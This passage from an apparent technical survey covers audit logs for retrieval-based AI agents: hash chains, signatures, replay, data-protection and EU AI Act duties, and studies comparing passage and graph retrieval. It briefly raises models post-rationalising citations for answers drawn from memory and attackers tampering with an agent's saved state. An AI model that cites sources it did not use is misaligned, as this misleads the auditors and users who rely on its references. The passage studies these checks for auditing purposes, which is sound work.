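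With such a function, a match with the deposited code shows that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the three entries since the deposit. It doesn't show that the entries were true. If the search had returned a page about Mendes and the software had logged Demme by mistake, the chain would still end in 917. A match also doesn't show that the log is complete, because a fourth event that the software never logged would leave no gap in the chain.

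A digital signature identifies who signed a log entry. The signer computes it from the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An operator who has signed a log can't easily disown it later, but can still sign false entries. For a retrieval step, a signature from the search provider might be more useful, because the auditor could then detect any change the operator made to the results.

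Attested execution also lets an auditor check which program produced a record. A processor with a protected area computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash together with the output. The auditor can then confirm that the published version of the logging program ran, rather than one that leaves out failed searches. The signature doesn't show that the program logs everything relevant, and it doesn't make a judgement that page D supports the claim about Mendes any more accurate. Wang and colleagues make the same point about attested traces in general.

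PROV-AGENT is among the surveyed systems whose descriptions report no protection against tampering. A system may have such protection without describing it, and the researchers coded the works without an independent second coder. Aryan and Ekaputra do mention one system, AuditableLLM, that prioritizes tamper resistance. Hash chains and signatures are common in other software, so they are probably nearly absent here because most of these logs were built for developers, who have little reason to guard against their own tampering.

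### No test of the whole chain

The survey also lists 25 benchmark entries, none of which tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through intermediate claims to the final answer and any repair. Retrieval benchmarks label evidence but have no tool calls. Security benchmarks include tool calls and attacks, but no labels that connect individual claims to evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that more tasks of the same kind won't close this gap, and that researchers would have to publish runs that others can replay, with labels for the relations between steps.

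Completeness is especially hard to test because nobody can count a log's missing entries by reading it. The practical way to test it is to build a reference system that logs everything it does, then compare the two logs. If the reference log has 50 events and the log under test has 45 of them, completeness is 90%.

Correctness poses a different problem because the same run may have several defensible graphs. Annotators might disagree, for example, about whether to draw a dependency on a passage that the model read but didn't need. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring each edge separately and giving less weight to edges on which annotators disagree. They also want separate scores for logged and inferred edges. Otherwise, a system could get a high average by logging the easy relations correctly and guessing the rest.

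### Replaying a whole run

An auditor who doubts a record can try to repeat the run. Repeating one search requires the old index and embedding model. A whole run also depends on the language model, which normally chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it computes. A developer can fix the random seed if the provider allows it. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, but describe requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

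Even a small chance of variation at each step makes a long run hard to reproduce. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating each of 20 steps exactly, given the same history, its chance of repeating the whole run is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A different ending in a single replay is therefore weak evidence that someone falsified the log. If the provider has withdrawn the model, an auditor cannot replay the run at all.

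The web changes too, so the operator has to store a snapshot of every page and list of results the agent received. During a replay, the software returns these stored responses instead of searching again. This works until the agent sends a query it didn't send the first time, because the store has no response for it. The auditor can then stop and examine where the runs diverged, or let the agent continue by sending the query to a fixed document collection, though the agent may then find pages that weren't available to it in the original run.

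Auditors can often avoid these problems by replaying only the software around the model. If the log contains the model's original responses, an auditor can feed them to that software and check whether it assembles the same prompts. The model doesn't have to run, so the result should be the same every time. An auditor can discover this way, for instance, that the software cut off the passage about Demme, but not what the model would have done with the full passage.

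Ablation requires new runs of the model, and Wang and colleagues say it takes one replay for each possible dependency. A run with 20 searches and ten passages per search has 200 passages to test. Repeating each test five times to allow for chance would take 1,000 replays, so an auditor would normally test only the few passages in dispute. Aryan and Ekaputra's system can identify actions worth replaying, but it can't yet replay them.

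The snapshots also need protection. Wang and colleagues cite research in which attackers tampered with an agent's saved state. If the hash chain includes a code for each snapshot, an auditor can detect a change made after the run.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

Full logs contain much that people would rather not have stored. A question about symptoms may reveal an illness, and a company's search agent may retrieve contracts or passwords. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts, answers and queries may contain sensitive information, so it does not record them by default. For developers who need this content, it recommends a separate store with its own access rules, with only a reference in the log.

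The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organisations may keep personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. A simple hash chain makes erasure difficult because removing an entry changes every later code. An operator can avoid this by storing the content separately and building the chain from the content's codes. In the toy example, the operator could delete the text of the passage about Demme and keep its value, 40, and the chain would still end in 917.

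If the deleted text was a person's name, anyone with a list of names could recover it by computing the code of each name and looking for a match with the code that remains. Adding a long random number to the text before computing the code, and deleting the number along with the text, prevents this. But the auditor can then no longer check what the passage said. The record still shows that an entry existed and when, which may be enough to show that the agent searched, but not that the source supported its claim.

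Redaction causes a similar loss. For each field it redacts, Aryan and Ekaputra's system stores a marker and the name of the rule it applied, but not the original value. An auditor can at least see that something is missing and why, which is better than having a log that only looks complete.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires some logs for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, deciding on public benefits and assessing creditworthiness. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system that answers the Oscar question for a film fan is in neither group. A similar system that helps a judge research facts and law is listed in Annex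 III, although the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. |
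| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control on the same terms, among other duties. |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision to a person it significantly affects. |

Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, someone who was refused a public benefit could use it.

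The Act's original dates were August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for the products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

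Whether an ordinary retrieval log would satisfy Article 12 depends on what the developer has set it to record. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it states only the purposes that the log must serve. A default OpenTelemetry log seems unlikely to serve them, because timestamps and token counts would not show, for example, that a judge's research assistant had cited a repealed statute. A log with the queries, document versions, prompts and answers would be much more likely to comply, if the organisation kept it for the required period.

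That log could still lack much of what an auditor needs. Article 12 doesn't require a link between each claim and its evidence, a hash chain or the ability to replay a run. The minimum retention period of six months may also be too short, since a dispute over a refused benefit can last longer. Data protection law may limit how long an organisation can keep the personal data in the log, although the GDPR's right to erasure exempts data that the organisation is legally required to keep.

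A log wouldn't by itself satisfy Article 86 either. An official who refused a benefit would have to explain, in terms the applicant can understand, how the system's answer was used in the decision and what the decision was based on. A list of retrieved passages helps with this only if the official knows which passages mattered. But the article doesn't expressly require an account of how the model arrived at its output, so the official could probably comply by saying that the system reported an income above the limit and that the office relied on that figure. The applicant would then know what to dispute, even if nobody could explain why the system had reported that income.

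## The retrieval methods compared on the same questions

The AI Act's logging rules apply equally to systems that search passages and systems that navigate a graph. Running both methods on the same documents and questions with the same language model can show whether the choice between them matters to an auditor. Several 2026 studies make this comparison, but they mostly measure answer quality. Where they measure traceability, they test whether the sources support the answer rather than whether the system used them to produce it.

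### A register of Swiss companies

In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) describe a system they built to answer questions about the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes legal notices such as company formations and bankruptcies. They turned seven million records into a graph. Some nodes come directly from the register's structured fields, and GPT-4o mini extracted others, which are people and companies mentioned only in the text of the notices. To answer a question, an agent chooses mainly from prepared database queries in at most four rounds, and then a final model call writes the answer.

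"Auditable" here means that a dashboard shows which tools the agent called, with which arguments, and which records came back. In one example, a user asks for the top ten cryptocurrency companies in Zürich by capital. The answer includes a note that the database returned seven results and that the agent filtered out three partial matches. The trace contains all seven records, so the user can see which three the agent dropped, but must rely on the agent's explanation of why.

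A returned record can also be wrong. In a manual check of 120 notices, 70.1% of the roles the model assigned to people and companies were right, and it found only 48.2% of the roles it should have. A user who sees one of these roles in the trace still has to check it against the notice.

For the main comparison, the researchers wrote 60 questions and checked the reference answers against the original notices. GPT-4o mini wrote every system's answers, and GPT-5 scored their correctness from 0 to 1.

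| System | Correctness | Retrieved evidence matches the reference answer | Matching evidence and a largely correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.14 | 28.3% | 6.7% |
| Word matching | 0.24 | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Both combined | 0.26 | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Graph agent, one tool call | 0.55 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Full graph agent | 0.83 | 95.0% | 80.0% |

The last two columns come closest to measuring traceability. They show that the full system's trace usually contained the evidence an auditor would need, but not that the model relied on it. A separate score for whether the retrieved text supported the answer's claims was misleading, because an answer that makes no claims has no unsupported ones. On a second set of 300 questions, word matching had the highest support score, 0.975, although 94% of its runs counted as unsuccessful.

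The embedding baseline was weak, and Capozzi and Helbing call it "intentionally simple". It used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model trained mainly on English, but the notices are in German, French or Italian. They report embedding more than half a million documents, but the graph has 2.2 million events, so the baseline may have lacked many notices.

The baselines also retrieved only once, whereas the full agent could try again after a failed search. This explains at most part of the gap, because the graph agent still scored about halfway between the best baseline and the full system when limited to a single tool call.

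### Requirements for aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft software have to trace each requirement back to the ones it derives from. Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, had GPT-5.4 write 1,132 artificial requirements in the style of DO-178C, a standard for such software. They then put 296 questions to five systems, three times each:

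- embedding search
- an agent that can search repeatedly
- the same agent with a tool for looking up links in a graph
- a graph walk, which starts from the eight best matches and follows links for up to two steps
- a router that picks one of the other four for each question.

GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second embedding model and ran three of the systems on 200 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

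This study did measure traceability, in the sense of support. Its main score is the F1 of an answer's citations against the requirements or paragraphs it should have cited. The table gives the scores for the three systems the researchers ran on both collections.

| Questions | Embedding search | Agent with graph lookup | Graph walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, 1 hop | 0.757 | 0.566 | 0.751 |
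| Requirements, 2 hops | 0.712 | 0.415 | 0.720 |
| Requirements, 3 or more hops | 0.089 | 0.219 | 0.172 |
| Wikipedia, 2 hops | 0.742 | 0.457 | 0.841 |
| Wikipedia, 3 hops | 0.415 | 0.296 | 0.632 |
| Wikipedia, 4 hops | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.463 |

On short requirements questions, embedding search and the graph walk were nearly tied. On those with three or more hops, embedding search came last and the agent with graph lookup came first. Embedding search also came last on these longer questions with the second embedding model, but none of the differences was statistically clear. On Wikipedia, the graph walk scored highest at every depth.

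The ranking also depends on whether one scores the retrieved items or the citations in the answer. On the requirements, the graph walk put an average of 14.9 items into the prompt, of which 12% were relevant. The model then cited 4.9 items, of which 48% were right. The graph walk is the worst system in every setting if everything retrieved counts as a citation, but the best overall or tied for best if one scores the citations in the answer. An auditor who receives only the list of retrieved items could therefore conclude that an answer is badly sourced when its citations are comparatively good.

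Akarsu and colleagues also had two models judge whether the retrieved text supported each answer. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4.1 accepted 88% of the answers and GPT-5.4 accepted 47%. When GPT-5.4 judged 300 cases twice on the same day, it changed 12% of its verdicts. Eleven weeks later it changed 44%, although the inputs were identical and the paper lists a fixed version of the model. GPT-4.1 agreed with its own earlier verdicts no more often than expected by chance. A difference in support between two retrieval methods could therefore come from the choice of judge, or from judging the two methods on different dates.

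### The same wrong answer five times

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) compares embedding search with OntoGraphRAG, which builds a graph from the passages and falls back on embedding search when it can't match the question to an entity. Both systems used the same passages, embedding model and language model (GPT-4o-mini). On six sets of questions, OntoGraphRAG was 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate, but none of these differences was statistically reliable.

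OntoGraphRAG logs the entities it matched, the paths it followed and the passages it retrieved. One question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the software matched the question to Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and then collected a coherent set of facts about him. The model answered "Ramesses II" in all five runs.

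Julka calls this failure retrieval-state lock-in. It defeats the common practice of estimating confidence by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. Among the wrong answers, all five samples agreed in 42% of cases for the graph system and 59% for embedding search. Such agreement could have other causes, so Julka treats these figures as upper limits on lock-in.

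In a stress test on two of the question sets, Julka turned off the fallback and several other components, and the share rose to 84%. In 158 of the 178 errors, the search had returned nothing and the model had answered from memory. An auditor can see an empty search in the log immediately. A search that matches the wrong entity is more dangerous, because the answer comes with matched entities and a readable path. Julka calls this "auditable wrongness".

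Two automatic checks use the log to look for such errors. The first tests whether the retrieved passages contradict the answer, and it caught the Osireion error. The second tests whether the graph connects the question to the answer. It rated the same error fairly low-risk because the graph connects the question to Ramesses II. At least one of the checks flagged 134 of the graph system's 141 errors with full agreement.

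However, the checks flag most other answers too. Julka's strictest rule accepts an answer only if it is in the more consistent half for its question set and neither check flags it. Only 86 of 1,117 answers pass, which implies that the checks flag roughly 85% of the more consistent half. Of the 86 accepted answers, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. The rule is therefore useful for finding a few answers that are likely to be correct, but a flag alone is weak evidence of an error.

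The study measured whether passages and graph connections supported the answers. The log doesn't link each claim to a path, so the study did not test whether the answers followed the logged paths. Julka leaves that test to future work.

### One agent with passage and graph tools

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a workshop paper for the database conference VLDB, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) gave one agent both kinds of tool. Like the Oscar question, each of their 510 questions needs many sources. One asks for every battle between the Dutch and the English in the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars, with the victor of each.

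The graph represents the structure of Wikipedia, with articles divided into sections and paragraphs and joined by links. It doesn't contain facts such as who won a battle. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with no tools, with embedding search over passages, and with that search plus the graph tools. Each count in the table is the median of three runs, which is why the passage search column adds up to 505 rather than 510.

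| | Passage search | Passage search and graph tools | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 58 | 142 | 174 |
| Wrong or incomplete | 84 | 191 | 301 |
| Declined to answer | 363 | 177 | 35 |
| Strict score | −31 | −49 | −127 |
| Score with partial credit | 35 | 63 | 40.5 |

Each version came first on a different measure. The version without tools gave the most fully correct answers. Passage search had the highest strict score, which is the number of fully correct answers minus the number of imperfect ones, because it declined to answer most often. The graph tools came first on the other score, which gives half a point for an answer that is incomplete but contains no errors.

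Of the questions it attempted, the agent answered about 41% fully correctly with passage search, 43% with the graph tools and 37% with no tools. The graph tools therefore mainly led the agent to attempt more questions. With them, it gave fewer faulty answers than with no tools, but more than twice as many as with passage search.

The agent hardly used the links between articles. It never called the tool that finds the shortest path between two articles, and it rarely requested an article's neighbours. Instead, it searched for titles, looked at the section headings and read selected sections, so the trace of such a run is closer to a list of what the agent read than to a path through a knowledge graph.

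Wedge and colleagues measured answer quality and the amount of text processed, but not traceability. They did not score the references and explanation that the agent returned with each answer. Those references would need checking for post-rationalisation (citing sources to support an answer already produced from memory), because the model answered 174 questions correctly without tools.

### Where a search loses the evidence

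Accuracy alone doesn't show why one method missed an answer that another found. *AtlasNav* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses traces to find where the agent failed. For each piece of evidence a question requires, it checks whether a document containing that evidence appeared in the agent's results, whether the agent opened the document, and whether the decisive passage entered the prompt. Such checks could explain why an answer to the Oscar question omitted Robert Zemeckis.

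They applied these checks to agents that explore the same documents in different ways. Two existing methods lost more evidence at each stage, although the document collection contained all of it. When every required piece of evidence reached the prompt, the agents answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

AtlasNav, the paper's own method, links documents in advance by topic, identity, event and relation, and still lets the agent search the original texts. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 7.47 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method and reduced the cost of answering by about 30%.

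These checks measure where an omission began, which support scores don't. They require a list of the necessary evidence like the one a benchmark includes, and an auditor usually doesn't have such a list.

### What tilts the comparisons

A graph's links can reveal part of the answer. In the Wikipedia test by Akarsu and colleagues, the only links joined paragraphs that together answered a question, so any link from a relevant paragraph led to another relevant one. When the researchers added links between irrelevant paragraphs, the graph walk's score fell by 0.02 to 0.09, but it still beat embedding search by 0.08 to 0.16. The links between relevant paragraphs remained, however, so this result doesn't show how a graph built without using the answers would perform.

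The 300 additional questions about Swiss companies have a similar problem, because GPT-5 wrote them from the results of queries on the system's own graph. Capozzi and Helbing traced 60 of the reference answers back to the register. The text of the notices was enough for only 14, and the other 46 also required structured data or links between records. A system that searches notices one at a time is at a disadvantage on such questions. GPT-5 also judged the answers, but the researchers wrote another 60 questions themselves, so for that set the same model was not both question writer and judge.

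Graph systems also often get more material to work with. The graph walk over aircraft requirements could put up to 15 items in the prompt, while embedding search got five. Without a run of embedding search with 15 items, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the graph. In the Swiss study, though, retrieving more documents by embedding search improved the answers only modestly, so more text doesn't always explain the difference.

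In the study by Wedge and colleagues, the agent had 11 tools with the graph and two without it. The researchers added instructions on using the graph tools efficiently after the agent read too many whole articles in preliminary tests. They reasonably consider these instructions part of the method, but the comparison tests the tools and the instructions together. Neo4j, the company whose graph database they used, funded the research.

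The bias can also favour embedding search. Julka used small collections of passages, many of them selected for the benchmark questions, and found that embedding search missed far more of the relevant passages as the collection grew. Terrenzi and colleagues compared their graph agent with simpler systems, but on different sets of questions. Few of these results justify choosing a retrieval method for a different collection without testing it there.

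### The people who check

Capozzi and Helbing acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their dashboard is easy to use or helps experts find errors. The other comparisons also measured how systems performed, not how well readers could check the answers. None of the comparisons tested whether citations, highlighted passages or graph paths best help people check an answer quickly, catch errors or avoid misplaced trust.

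The errors in these studies suggest that the best record depends on the kind of mistake. For the Osireion question, a path to Ramesses II would probably reassure a reader, but the retrieved passages contradict that answer. A citation to the pages containing those passages would help only readers who opened them and found the right sentence.

In one conversation about a Swiss company, the agent treated the company in liquidation as a separate firm connected to the original, and overcounted the company's connections in its next answer. A reader who saw the two names in a graph might well accept that count, so the notice about the change of status would be better evidence than the graph.

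A reader could not identify a wrongly excluded company from the passages or paths behind the listed ones. In the cryptocurrency example, a reader needs the seven returned records to check whether the agent was right to drop three of them.

Checking time probably depends on how much a record includes. A reader who checks everything the graph walk retrieved has to read about 15 requirements, about 13 of them irrelevant. Checking only the citations means reading about five, but it could miss an uncited requirement that affected the answer.

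A controlled study could show the same mix of right and wrong answers to three groups of readers, giving each group a different form of record. It would measure the time per answer, the share of wrong answers that readers accept and the share of right answers that they reject. The last measure is needed because readers could catch every error by rejecting every answer. Asking readers how much they trust the system would not be enough, because a convincing path could raise their trust in both right and wrong answers.

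Such a study would need to be fairly large. If readers caught 60% of errors with citations and 70% with highlighted passages, the researchers would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers for each form of record to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reader judged ten wrong answers, the study would need at least 35 readers per group, and probably more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.
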